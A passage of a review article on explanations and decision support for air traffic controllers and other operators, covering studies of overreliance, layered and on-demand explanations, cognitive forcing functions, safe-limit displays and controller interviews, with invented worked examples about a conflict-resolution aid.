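The students also showed little sign of being able to tell right advice from wrong. They followed 72% of the right advice to turn and 68% of the wrong advice, which gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of only about 0.12. The second percentage is rough because each student saw only four wrong recommendations.

In the second experiment, all 56 students knew from their instructions what information the aid used, and half of them also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. The aid made fewer mistakes when its confidence was higher.

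| Confidence shown | Recommendations to turn | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 75–80% | 9 | 0 |
| 70–74% | 11 | 3 |
| 65–69% | 12 | 5 |

Students who saw these figures followed 76.2% of the right advice, compared with 74.5% for the others. They also followed more of the wrong advice, 60.6% against 51.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the figures had no clear effect on trust or on the distance between the ships.

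One possible reason is that students could already see which cases were difficult. On average, they followed the aid's advice in 81% of easy cases and 64% of difficult ones. The percentages the aid showed were also misleading if taken literally, because it was always right when it showed 75–80% but right only seven times out of 12 when it showed 65–69%. Students would have needed to know this to make much use of a difference of ten percentage points.

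The confidence figures therefore added nothing measurable to the instructions, but the experiment doesn't show that instructions work better than confidence figures. Testing that would require four groups, given instructions only, confidence figures only, both or neither. It would also be rash to generalise from students who steered to avoid one ship at a time for about 45 minutes. They had read the instructions just before starting, whereas a controller may have heard about the missing weather data ten months earlier.

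### What trained pilots didn't know

Airline pilots have much more training than these students and use their automation every working day. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied what pilots knew about the flight management system, the computer that navigates the aircraft and can guide it along a programmed route. They collected pilots' accounts of the automation behaving unexpectedly, then observed pilots using it in a simulator.

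The pilots coped well with routine tasks. Unusual situations, especially urgent ones, revealed gaps and mistakes in their understanding of the system's modes. Some pilots didn't know they had these gaps. A few familiar methods are enough for most flights, so a pilot who sticks to them may never discover a mistaken belief about the rest of the system.

Sarter and Woods also found that some pilots could state a relevant fact when asked but didn't use it in flight. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. A controller could write in an exam that the aid has no weather data and still approve the turn into the storm a week later. To test whether the controller can use the knowledge, an instructor would have to add an unannounced storm to a simulated shift.

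This is a good reason to keep the reminder on the screen during operation. But if "weather not checked" appears next to every proposal all year, controllers will probably stop reading it. The supervisor could switch it on at the briefing on days when storms are likely.

Perhaps the phaser panel gave better results because it was simple. It had only a few components, and participants practised each procedure until they got it right three times in a row. A flight management system has many modes that affect one another, and no training course can cover every combination. Kieras and Bovair warned that a system can be so complex that learning its device model brings no advantage.

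### Forgetting and updates

Participants who had learned the phaser model forgot little in a week, but controllers would have to remember the aid's limits for months or years between the occasions when those limits matter. In a 2014 study, Steve Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

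The study concerns flying skills rather than knowledge of automation, but the controller's check for storms seems closer to the second group of tasks. The finding also agrees with Bainbridge's argument that people need to use knowledge often to retrieve it efficiently. Even recent knowledge can fail to help, as the 737 MAX bulletin was only four months old when the second crash happened.

Once an update has made the training out of date, a controller can't rely on EASA's latent explainability, even if they remember everything they were taught. The invented test results for the controller's aid show how an improvement can do harm. Suppose a busy controller checks proposals only when an aircraft is climbing or descending, and catches 80% of the unsafe ones.

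| Unsafe proposals in 20,000 test conflicts | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft level | 95 | 150 |
| An aircraft climbing or descending | 120 | 20 |
| Total | 215 | 170 |
| Missed by the controller | 95 + 24 = 119 | 150 + 4 = 154 |

The new version makes 21% fewer unsafe proposals, but the controller now approves 29% more of them, because most of the remaining mistakes are in conflicts the controller doesn't check.

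A notice about the update might not help much. A controller who knows that the error rate is 0.8% among 19,000 level conflicts still doesn't know which ones to check, and might not have time to check them all. Before releasing the new version, the developers would have to find out which proposals controllers check and test the new version against those habits. They might then decide to keep the old version.

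### Reviewing decisions afterwards

A debriefing after the shift gives the controller time to read a full explanation, and by then everyone knows what happened to the aircraft. It can also correct false beliefs before they matter again. During normal work, a controller who approves a poor turn may never find out that it was poor, because the crew asks for a different heading ten minutes later, when another controller is handling the flight.

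If the controllers review only incidents, they will see the aid at its worst and may start to reject good advice. They will also miss unsafe proposals that someone approved but that happened to do no harm. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary decisions would correct both problems.

Operators can also learn from colleagues' cases. If one conflict in 93 produces an unsafe proposal, a controller who handles 20 conflicts per shift would see one about every five shifts, and very few of those would involve a storm. Fifty controllers working one shift each would see about 11. A shared collection of cases could show each controller problems they might not otherwise encounter for years.

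There is good evidence that debriefings help people learn. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli found that debriefings improved performance by about 25% on average compared with control groups. But the participants mostly reviewed their own actions or those of their team. Reviewing a computer's reasons is different, partly because the explanation may be false and leave the controller with a worse mental model than before.

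There is little evidence on that kind of review, and it isn't very encouraging. The students in the 2024 vehicle experiment learned after every mission whether the advice had been right, and still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice. In the hostile-ship experiment, people who had seen the aid's reasons did not do clearly better than the others once the aid was removed. Neither experiment included a debriefing with time to discuss what had gone wrong. A fair test would have two groups of controllers review the same recorded conflicts, one with the aid's reasons and one without, and compare how much wrong advice each group rejected a few months later.

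## Simple outputs, full explanations or layers on request?

Even if training and debriefings work well, the designer still has to decide what the controller's screen shows during the two minutes. The designer can fix the amount of detail, let the operator choose it, or have software choose it. EASA's guidance describes all three options, but the manufacturer still has to find out which suits its operators. The designer can also leave the aid's reasoning off the screen and draw the limits of safe action instead, so that the operator can see whether the advice stays within them.

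### Five screens for the same turn

| Design | What the controller sees when the aid proposes the turn |
|---|---|
| Output alone | "B left 20." |
| Fixed detailed display | The turn, the extra miles for each option, the blocked climb, the expected gap behind A and the data sources, every time |
| Layers the controller opens (adaptable) | "B left 20", with one button for the reasons and another for the data and the projected gap |
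| Detail the system adjusts (adaptive) | "B left 20" for two level aircraft in the afternoon peak, and the full reasons for a climbing aircraft or on a quiet night |
| Limits drawn on the radar display | A shaded sector ahead of B covering every heading that would bring it too close to A, and the proposed turn as a line outside the sector |

The output alone takes almost no time to read. It is the best choice when the aid is far more reliable than a hurried person, or when the controller can judge the turn from the traffic anyway. But a wrong proposal looks the same as a right one, so the controller will catch the mistake only if they already know where to look.

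A fixed detailed display works well if operators use it often enough to know where everything is and can compare it with the situation at a glance, as with the bar charts in the vehicle task. It fails when people stop reading it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* started from the assumption that participants would look at every explanation with equal care, but found that they often didn't read them in detail. It raises the question of whether people would read more closely when the AI contradicts their own first choice. That would be hard to measure, because testing whether people understood an explanation may itself make them read it more carefully.

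Layers on request suit jobs with many easy cases and a few difficult ones, or teams of novices and experts who need different amounts of detail. They fail when operators don't open the layer they need. Automatic adjustment means a busy operator doesn't have to manage the display, but it fails when the software assesses the case or the operator incorrectly.

### Drawing the limits of safe action

Around 1990, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design, the approach behind the last row of the table. "Ecological" refers to the operator's environment. The display shows the constraints of that environment instead of the computer's reasoning. In a process plant, for example, a single graphic might link the flow into a tank, the flow out and the water level. If more water enters than leaves and the level doesn't rise, the operator can see that something is wrong and suspect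 a leak, even if nobody has written a procedure for it. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted operators to be able to act directly on what they see in familiar situations and still have the information to reason through unfamiliar ones.

For the two converging aircraft, the constraint is a matter of geometry. Suppose both fly at 450 knots, or 7.5 nautical miles a minute, and have to stay five miles apart. If B turns by an angle *θ*, the closest they will come is

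gap = √2 × *d* × sin(*θ*/2)

Here *d* is each aircraft's distance to the crossing point when B turns, so √2 × *d* is the distance between them at that moment. The formula uses half the angle because, at equal speeds, a turn by B changes its direction of motion relative to A by half as much. The formula ignores the time B takes to turn.

| B turns after | Smallest safe turn | Gap after a 20-degree turn |
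|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 9.0 degrees | 11.1 miles |
| 2 minutes | 13.5 degrees | 7.4 miles |
| 3 minutes | 18.1 degrees | 5.5 miles |
| 4 minutes | 27.3 degrees | 3.7 miles |

The display shades a narrow sector on both sides of B's track, and the sector widens as the aircraft approach each other. The line for the proposed turn stays outside the sector for a little over three minutes, so the controller can see that the turn is safe, and for how long, without seeing the formula.

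This check doesn't depend on the neural network, because the display calculates the sector from the radar positions. If the network proposed a turn of five degrees, the line would fall inside the shading, whatever had caused the mistake. If the designers also shaded storms from the weather radar, the display would show the left turn running into one, even though the aid has no weather data. An explanation of the network's reasoning can't offer this protection, because it comes from the same inputs as the advice.

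Software that can calculate the sector could also block every proposal inside it, and the manufacturer should probably have it do that as well as display the sector. The controller would then use the display for questions the software can't settle, such as how close to a storm a particular crew is willing to fly.

This kind of display typically fails because its designers forgot a limit. Without the weather radar, the space to B's left would be blank, which on this display means that B can go there. In heavy traffic, the shading may soon cover most of the screen, because each nearby aircraft adds a sector. Climbing aircraft are also hard to show on a flat map, and the controller's aid makes the most mistakes with them.

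In experiments with a simulated plant of pumps, heaters and reservoirs, Vicente and his colleagues found that people diagnosed faults better with an ecological display than with one that showed only the state of the equipment. But the participants had no aid to accept or reject, so the result supports the idea only indirectly.

### What people choose when they have a choice

In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues tested layered displays more directly, with two experiments on the vehicle task. They reasoned that people who ask for detail must think it valuable, and may therefore read it more thoroughly than people who get it automatically. If so, letting people choose whether to see the detail could improve the correct rejection rate, which fixed high transparency had failed to do.

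In Experiment 1, participants had six seconds to look at a mission without the advice. They rated its difficulty from 1 to 10, then chose the low- or high-transparency screen and had up to 24 seconds to decide. They did 50 missions this way and 100 in which the computer assigned the screen. In Experiment 2, participants did 50 missions with each fixed screen and 50 in which they started with low transparency and could click at any time to see the detail.

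| Measure | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose high detail | 39% | 43% |
| Participants who never chose it | 12 (16%) | 21 (24%) |
| Participants who always chose it | 4 (5%) | 12 (14%) |

The detail opened immediately and added little clutter, yet participants left it closed on more than half of the missions. The researchers had made it easy to view because people in a pilot study had been even more reluctant to open it than expected.

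Perceived difficulty influenced how much detail participants chose. In Experiment 1, they rated the missions for which they chose high detail 5.5 for difficulty on average, and the others 3.9. The stakes had no clear influence. Participants lost more of their bonus for mistakes on missions labelled high-risk, but they chose high detail on 40% of those missions and 37% of the low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

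Letting participants choose the level of transparency didn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong. In Experiment 1, the hit rate was 91% when participants chose, 92% with fixed high transparency and 88% with fixed low transparency. Correct rejection rates did not differ significantly in either experiment. In Experiment 1, participants who could choose were also more inclined to agree with the advice than those with fixed low transparency (*c* was −0.42 against −0.30), so they had some of the drawbacks of detail as well as the benefits.

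In Experiment 1, workload was higher when participants had to choose, although that block was half as long. In Experiment 2, participants rated their workload after every mission, and there was no clear difference. They had a better hit rate and trusted the Recommender slightly more when they could choose than when they had the low-transparency screen. Choosing had no other significant advantage over a fixed screen in that experiment.

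Tatasciore and colleagues are cautious about the result. Fixed high transparency did not significantly improve sensitivity overall, so a choice between high and low could hardly have helped much either. They consider this a real possibility for Experiment 1, but it is a less convincing explanation for Experiment 2, where the effect of fixed transparency was closer to that in their earlier work.

The researchers also hesitate to say that people opened the detail too rarely. Participants chose it for harder missions, so simply comparing missions with and without it would understate its usefulness. They also expect people to ask for detail more often when an aid is less reliable. Experienced operators might use the choice better, but these experiments give a manufacturer no reason to expect an "open" button to improve decisions.

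### Skipping layers or stepping through them

An earlier experiment had more favourable results. *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations that people requested as needed with explanations that they had to step through in a fixed order. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people with the request system opened the detail on 68% of trials. They decided faster and trusted the agent more, with similar accuracy.

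The same team had described the method in a workshop paper in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, the proceedings compiled by Madumal, Singh and colleagues (2018). Thirty-six students used uninhabited vehicles to watch over sites on land and at sea. For each alert, an agent proposed two plans, and the student picked the better one or rejected both. The plans were based on three layers of information: the input as the agent perceived it, what the agent inferred from it, and what it predicted would happen.

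| Measure | Detail on request | Every layer in order |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55% | 51% |
| Response time (apparently in seconds) | 55 | 65 |
| Trust rating | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The differences in time and trust were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. The paper also claims a lower workload, though its tables contain no measure of workload.

The two studies compared optional detail with different alternatives. The students in Vered's study either chose their layers or had to go through all of them, so every layer they skipped saved time. In the vehicle task, the fixed high-transparency screen showed everything at once and participants could ignore any part of it without clicking, so choosing saved little time. Both results make sense if optional detail is quicker than compulsory detail but no better for accuracy than a well-arranged screen that is always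 visible.

Differences between the tasks may also explain why people opened the detail more often in one experiment than in the other. Vered's students saw no explanation unless they asked, took about a minute per decision and were wrong almost half the time. Participants in the vehicle task could work out the answer from the map.

Letting people interact with explanations doesn't seem to be enough to prevent uncritical agreement. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a paper on decision support for pilots, mentions a study by Liu and colleagues in which interactive explanations meant to increase engagement did not reduce overreliance.

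### Knowing when to ask

Layers on request are hard to use well because the controller has to suspect a problem with the proposal to know which layer to open, and a controller who already suspects the right problem hardly needs the explanation. Controllers need an explanation most when they are busy or have lost track of the traffic, which is also when they are least able to notice that they need one.

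Participants in the vehicle task asked for detail when a mission looked hard to them, but the aid isn't necessarily wrong on the missions people find hard. People find the comparison harder when two factors are equally important, but the Recommender can miss a rain symbol on an easy mission too. In Experiment 1, participants had to choose whether to ask for detail before they saw the advice, so a surprising recommendation couldn't prompt them to look further. The controller's bad turn might involve two level aircraft on a clear part of the screen, with nothing to prompt a second look.

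How many mistakes people catch depends on which cases they open, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are wrong, and the controller opens the detail for 40 of the 100. The controller catches 80% of mistakes with the detail open and 40% without it.

| Wrong proposals among the 40 opened | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|
| 8 (mistakes usually look suspicious) | 7.2 |
| 4 (no better than chance) | 5.6 |
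| 1 (mistakes usually look harmless) | 4.4 |

A controller who read the detail every time would catch eight. Layers can beat that only if people read the detail more carefully when they have asked for it, as Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped. If they then caught 95% instead of 80%, the figure in the top row would rise to 8.4. The example assumes more benefit from explanations than there was in the vehicle task, where the extra detail didn't increase correct rejections.

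The display should therefore show, without a click, any fact that gives the operator reason to look further, such as "weather not checked". The extra miles for each option can be shown on request. The rest could sensibly follow the order of Vered's layers, which put inputs before reasoning. A controller who opened the inputs layer would see radar, flight plans and wind listed, and might notice that weather radar was missing.

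### Prompts on difficult cases

The system could also signal when the operator should open the detailed explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest a difficulty score for each mission, perhaps based on how well the operator has done on similar missions without help.

The controller's aid could prompt for a closer look whenever an aircraft is climbing or descending. In the invented test results from before, this would happen in 1,000 of 20,000 conflicts, which include 120 of the 215 unsafe proposals. Prompting on 5% of proposals would therefore cover 56% of the unsafe ones, which would use the controller's attention efficiently.

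However, 88% of the prompts would accompany good proposals, and controllers might gradually stop responding to them. The other 95 unsafe proposals and the turn toward the storm would come without a prompt. Once controllers are used to prompts, they may take the lack of one as a sign that the turn is safe.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A more forceful remedy is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions, and medicine uses some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions online with 199 people.

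Participants saw pictures of meals and, for each one, had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. The others had one of three forcing designs: they clicked a button to see the suggestion, made their own choice first and could then change it, or waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

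| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced the number of people who followed wrong advice, but people without any AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. The designs also didn't significantly improve accuracy across all meals. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. People had become more willing to reject both right and wrong advice.

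The published effect is for the three designs combined, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them. So the experiment can't show that requiring a first judgement works better than providing a button. The button also isn't quite the same as a layered explanation, because it hid the advice as well as the reasons.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by their "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. The forcing designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions only in the higher-scoring half, where it fell from 77% to 57%. These people also trusted and liked the forcing designs less. An employer who introduced such a design might therefore face resistance from the operators who benefited most.

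Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments on partial explanations, which leave people to complete the reasoning. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People relied less on wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with no explanation, and least with full explanations.

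That counts against the idea that showing less makes people think more. Perhaps a full explanation did better because it was easy to check. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task without help.

Another variant gives the reasons but withholds the recommendation. The theory, as described in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, is that people think harder when they have to draw the conclusion themselves. But the students in Gegoff's vehicle experiment made worse choices without a recommendation than with one. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, add that some remedies for overreliance seem to make it worse by implying that the AI suits the task better than it does. They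 think researchers have focused too much on whether people accept advice and too little on how it affects their thinking.

With a required first judgement, controllers have to find a solution before seeing the aid's proposal, so they will look at the traffic and probably see the storm. But they also do all the work that the aid was supposed to save, and if the alert comes late, they don't have time for a 30-second wait. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. An air traffic service could also use it in training, or on quiet shifts, to keep controllers in the habit of finding their own solutions.

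### Leaving the choice to the system

If software adjusts explanations automatically, busy operators don't have to judge how much they need. Steven Wark and his colleagues describe such a system in the proceedings from Madumal and colleagues. One person supervises more than a dozen uninhabited vehicles, and software records which inputs and processing steps led to each output. When something changes, the software builds an explanation with several levels of detail and shortens it according to the operator's likely needs, previous use of the system and current workload. The operator gets a notification and can play the explanation, which a virtual narrator presents with maps and a timeline. The paper doesn't report a test of whether the system improves decisions.

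It is reasonable to give a busy operator less detail and to give more detail for a difficult case, but these two rules can contradict each other. On a stormy afternoon the controller is busy and the conflicts are difficult, so the designers have to decide which rule takes priority. If the system follows the first rule, it leaves out its reasons just when the controller is least likely to notice a mistake, but if it follows the second, it shows the longest explanations in the busiest minutes.

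Under either rule, the software would classify the turn toward the storm as a simple case and show the short version. A safer rule would let the software shorten the reasons but require it to always show the aid's known limits.

### Asking in words

Large language models allow a different kind of layer, in which the operator types a question and gets an answer in sentences. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared such a system with a dashboard of charts and tables. They gave each of 134 industrial decision-makers one of the two systems and three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity, meaning that each task required them to find and combine more pieces of information than the last.

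People who used the conversational system reported less workload overall and finished the simpler tasks faster. Both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither system consistently made participants more accurate, and participants did not prefer the conversational one as the sole basis for later decisions. Their self-rated skill with data didn't reliably change the results.

The researchers based their comparison on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people solve problems better when the form of the information matches the task. In a conversation, the user receives facts one at a time and has to remember the earlier ones, while a dashboard keeps them all in view. This matters more when a decision depends on several facts at once, as when a controller compares a proposed turn with a dozen aircraft.

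The experiment took place online with data that didn't change while people worked, so it can't show how either system would perform in live traffic, but it suggests where conversation might help. "Why not climb?" has a short answer, and typing the question on a quiet night may be easier than searching through layers. "Did you check the weather?" would be more useful, but only a controller who already has doubts would think to ask it. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining conversation with a graphical overview and evidence that users can verify. For the controller, the radar display could always show the limits of safe action, with the option to type questions when there is time.

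## What do air traffic controllers want and use?

Most of the experiments on deadlines, second tasks and optional detail used students or online volunteers. Unlike them, working controllers often have their own plan before they look at the aid's proposal. Several research teams have interviewed controllers about explanations or tried out prototypes with them. The results cover what controllers say they want, whether they accept the advice, and whether they catch its errors. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but a controller could ask for a reason, find it convincing, and still send B toward the storm.

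### How a controller resolves a conflict

Eurocontrol's centre in Maastricht handles aircraft above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) describes how its controllers work, based on earlier research and observations of two controllers for two hours each.

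The controller compares the altitudes of two aircraft, then their directions, and considers their speeds only if the aircraft could still meet. A software tool can calculate how close they will come. Some conflicts disappear without intervention, so the controller may wait and check again. If the controller has to intervene, they usually remember a standard solution from training or earlier shifts. For two aircraft crossing at right angles, this is normally to turn the slower one behind the faster one. Only unusual conflicts require a new solution, which takes more time and effort.

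Suppose aircraft A is slower than aircraft B, and the controller plans to turn A right to pass behind B. If the aid proposes the same turn, the controller only has to recognise it. If it proposes turning B left, the controller has to check what is to B's left, when B can return to its course, and whether the return will cause another conflict. The controller must also remember the original plan to compare the two. An aid can therefore make a routine conflict harder by proposing a good solution that the controller didn't expect. De Rooij and colleagues didn't measure this effect, but it follows from the steps they describe.

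### When do controllers want an explanation?

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed air traffic control officers (ATCOs), including three instructors, from four countries. In online sessions lasting two to three and a half hours, the controllers imagined managing a busy sector when an AI detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. For each of 11 goals or situations, the researchers then asked whether the controllers would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation.

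| Situation | Controllers who needed an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Finding out why two similar conflicts led to different advice | 6 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 |
| Doubting a new system | 1, and 2 more on request |
| Agreeing with the advice | 0, and 1 on request |

All eight controllers would accept advice that matched their own assessment. If they disagreed with the advice, more would reject it than accept it. One said, "mostly if I reject [the advisory], I don't need explanation", but another thought an explanation could completely change their decision, for example by pointing out something they had missed.

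The controllers most often needed explanations for reports and conversations with supervisors, but they ranked these last among the 11 goals, with median ranks of 9.25 and 9.5. They ranked making sure that the advice was safe first, with a median of 1.5, and wanted explanations for that too. With only eight controllers, the differences in ranking could be chance. Still, a manufacturer who only counted requests for explanations might build a good tool for writing reports and neglect what controllers need in the two minutes before the turn.

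A controller's agreement with the aid is weak evidence that its advice is right, because the aid's network learned from controllers' past decisions and will often propose what a controller would have done anyway. If the controller's first idea is also to turn B left, and neither that idea nor the aid's proposal takes the storm into account, the match will look like confirmation. The controllers in the study were least interested in an explanation when the proposal matched their own idea.

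### Supervising drones near an airport

Drone traffic may become too dense for anyone to direct each aircraft, so the supervisor will depend more on automation. In *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, Zou and Borst (2026) surveyed 12 licensed controllers and 12 drone experts about a planned system that would route drones around crewed aircraft near Rotterdam The Hague Airport. Participants rated how useful 20 kinds of information would be in a simple situation, a complex one with several drones, and one where the automation failed. They rated the information first from descriptions and then, for the simple and complex situations only, from pictures of possible displays.

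Both groups preferred operational information, such as the new route and how close the drone would come to other aircraft, over information about how the algorithm had searched for the route. More than a quarter of the controllers would never display the search. Participants found information about the inner workings more useful when the automation failed and less useful when there were many drones.

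In the survey, the system couldn't find a route, a failure any supervisor would notice. The survey therefore can't show what people would look at if the system drew a plausible but unsafe route.

Drone experts tended to like seeing the probability that two aircraft would come too close, but some controllers didn't. One explained that "ATC does not control considering probability". Controllers put more weight on where the aircraft would come closest and how far apart they would be. A display of the system's uncertainty might therefore suit a supervisor with a background in drones better than a former tower controller.

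Zou and Borst also asked participants how they would want to intervene. In each group, more than half of the first choices were to control the drones directly, rather than close off airspace or give the algorithm new constraints. This shows that people who see a problem want to be able to act on it, though direct control may be unrealistic if one person supervises dozens of drones.

Vaiopoulos (2023), in *Interface design for human-automation collaboration in highly automated ATC environments*, showed 15 active Maastricht controllers a prototype that added visual explanations to the radar display. The explanations helped them understand the automation's plans and reasoning. Like the survey, however, the evaluation didn't include moving traffic. The controllers studied static scenarios with no pilots calling, so it's unclear whether they would understand the display, or even look at it, in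 live traffic. Their opinions of the prototype also correlated with their attitudes to new technology in general, so a good rating may partly reflect who took part.

### Does an explanation make advice more acceptable?

The European research project MAHALO varied how closely the advice matched each controller's own way of solving conflicts, and how much the display explained. The simplest display showed only a line for the proposed heading and speed. Another added a diagram of the possible solutions, much like the display of safe limits in the previous section, and the most detailed also had text. According to Fennedy and colleagues, matching the controller's style had clear effects on the controllers' responses, but the amount of explanation did not. Zou and Borst add that controllers accepted personalised advice more easily than transparent advice.

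A manufacturer that wants controllers to accept its aid might therefore do better to make the aid imitate their habits than to make it explain its reasoning. But personalised advice is less likely to show controllers a better solution, and they may check it less because it looks familiar.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on 21 people at a training school in Toulouse. The 11 experts, mostly instructors, averaged 15 years of experience, and the 10 students were about to finish training. For each conflict, a program generated many combinations of flight paths, discarded most of the poor ones, and varied and combined the rest until it found a good solution.

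On the plain screen, participants saw the solution, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The other screen was a heat map of the paths the program had tried, with green areas where an aircraft could fly safely and red areas where it would come within seven nautical miles of another. A controller could use the map to see why an aircraft shouldn't turn the other way, or how long it could wait before turning.

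The researchers measured workload by electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They divided the strength of theta waves at the front of the head, which tends to rise with mental effort, by the strength of alpha waves further back, which tends to fall. They also calculated an EEG index of acceptance from differences between the left and right sides of the forehead, and gave participants questionnaires. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

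| Measure | Heat map compared with plain screen | Students compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (EEG) | Lower (p = 0.034) | No clear difference (p = 0.454) |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher (p = 0.048) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Expected benefit for their work | No clear difference (p = 0.620) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Acceptance (EEG) | No clear difference (p = 0.070) | No clear difference (p = 0.094) |

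The heat map's effects were small. The choice of screen accounted for about 2% of the variation in workload and 7% of the variation in willingness to use the tool, while expertise accounted for 25% of the variation in willingness. The results for each screen came from a single scenario after a warm-up, and Cartocci and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

Participants were less favourable to the heat map in interviews. Students generally liked it, but the experts ultimately preferred the plain screen because they worried that the coloured areas would clutter the display and hide important information. Participants thought the heat map would be more useful for training and planning than for live traffic. The statistical tests showed no sign that it affected experts and students differently, but the sample was so small that the tests could easily have missed a difference.

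Some participants, especially students, began to doubt their own solutions when the program proposed a different one. Cartocci and colleagues thought this could cause delays and reduce situation awareness, which fits the idea that unexpected advice is harder to evaluate.

Cartocci and colleagues suggest that tools like the heat map could lead to fewer errors and faster decisions, but they collected only EEG data, questionnaires and interviews. Lower workload could mean that the heat map made the solution easier to check, or that participants checked it less. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by testing participants with wrong solutions.

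### When is an explanation too much?

In the European project TAPAS, Spanish air traffic staff used two prototypes in real-time simulations in Madrid. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, reports the results from observation, questionnaires and discussions with participants.

The first prototype was for planning traffic a day ahead, when staff delay flights or limit their altitude to keep sectors from becoming too busy. A neural network proposed the changes, and a simpler model that imitated it generated the explanations. Participants considered the explanations appropriate but sometimes had trouble getting to them. They didn't need to see every step of the calculation during operations, though they thought it might help in training and certification. They wanted a summary of the effects on each sector, such as the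 total delay saved, and liked being able to trace those effects back to individual flights.

They also didn't expect much explanation from a system that worked. They already use a Eurocontrol program that allocates delays without explaining them, and they trust it because it solves the problem. But the controller with the storm has only two minutes to notice a bad result, compared with a day for a planner.

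The second prototype was for that kind of decision. It looked ten minutes ahead for conflicts in two sectors of upper airspace near Madrid, and listed possible instructions in order of how likely they were to work. The researchers first put the list on a separate screen, then moved it to the radar screen. The controllers found this very useful because they didn't have to look away from the traffic.

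Controllers said they would mainly need five things: which aircraft were in conflict, how soon, how close they would come, the best solution, and when the aircraft could return to its planned route. They wanted one solution by default, with others available on request. Most thought more information wouldn't have changed their understanding, because they had little time and could rely on their experience. They tended to accept solutions they wouldn't have chosen, as long as these solved the conflict. Controllers in Fennedy's study more often said they would reject advice they disagreed with. Perhaps people are more flexible when handling real-time traffic than they predict in an interview, but the two studies also involved different people and systems.

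Valle and colleagues conclude that users value explanations less than seeing a solution's effects before they decide. When a solution is very complex, users may have neither the time nor the ability to understand its explanation. In CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, project coordinator José Manuel Cordero makes a similar point with a comparison to chess. He says some moves need no explanation and others need a lot, but beyond some point, more detail adds nothing and users have to trust the underlying logic.

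TAPAS didn't measure where that point is, so designers can't use its findings to set a maximum number of words or seconds for an explanation. The point seems to depend on the time available and on familiarity, since participants appreciated explanations in training but stopped examining them once they understood the approach.

None of the five items on the controllers' list covers what the aid leaves out, such as weather data. The SAT model and EASA's suggested contents for an explanation omit this too.

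### Fitting the detail to the moment

Researchers are trying to provide more detail without always showing all of it. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* (Venditti, Minaskan Karabid and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant for airports with a single runway. The assistant suggests the order in which aircraft should land and take off, and explains every change in writing. The controller can open further levels of detail.

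Construal level theory is a psychological theory of how people think about near and distant events. For example, someone might think of next year's holiday as "a rest" and tomorrow's as a list of things to pack. For a runway, the first level of information might be "departure moved to reduce delay", and a deeper level might list the gaps between particular aircraft. The theory helps designers sort the information, but it doesn't determine how the screen should look. Venditti and colleagues' abstract describes the design method and how they applied it to the assistant, but gives no results from tests with controllers.

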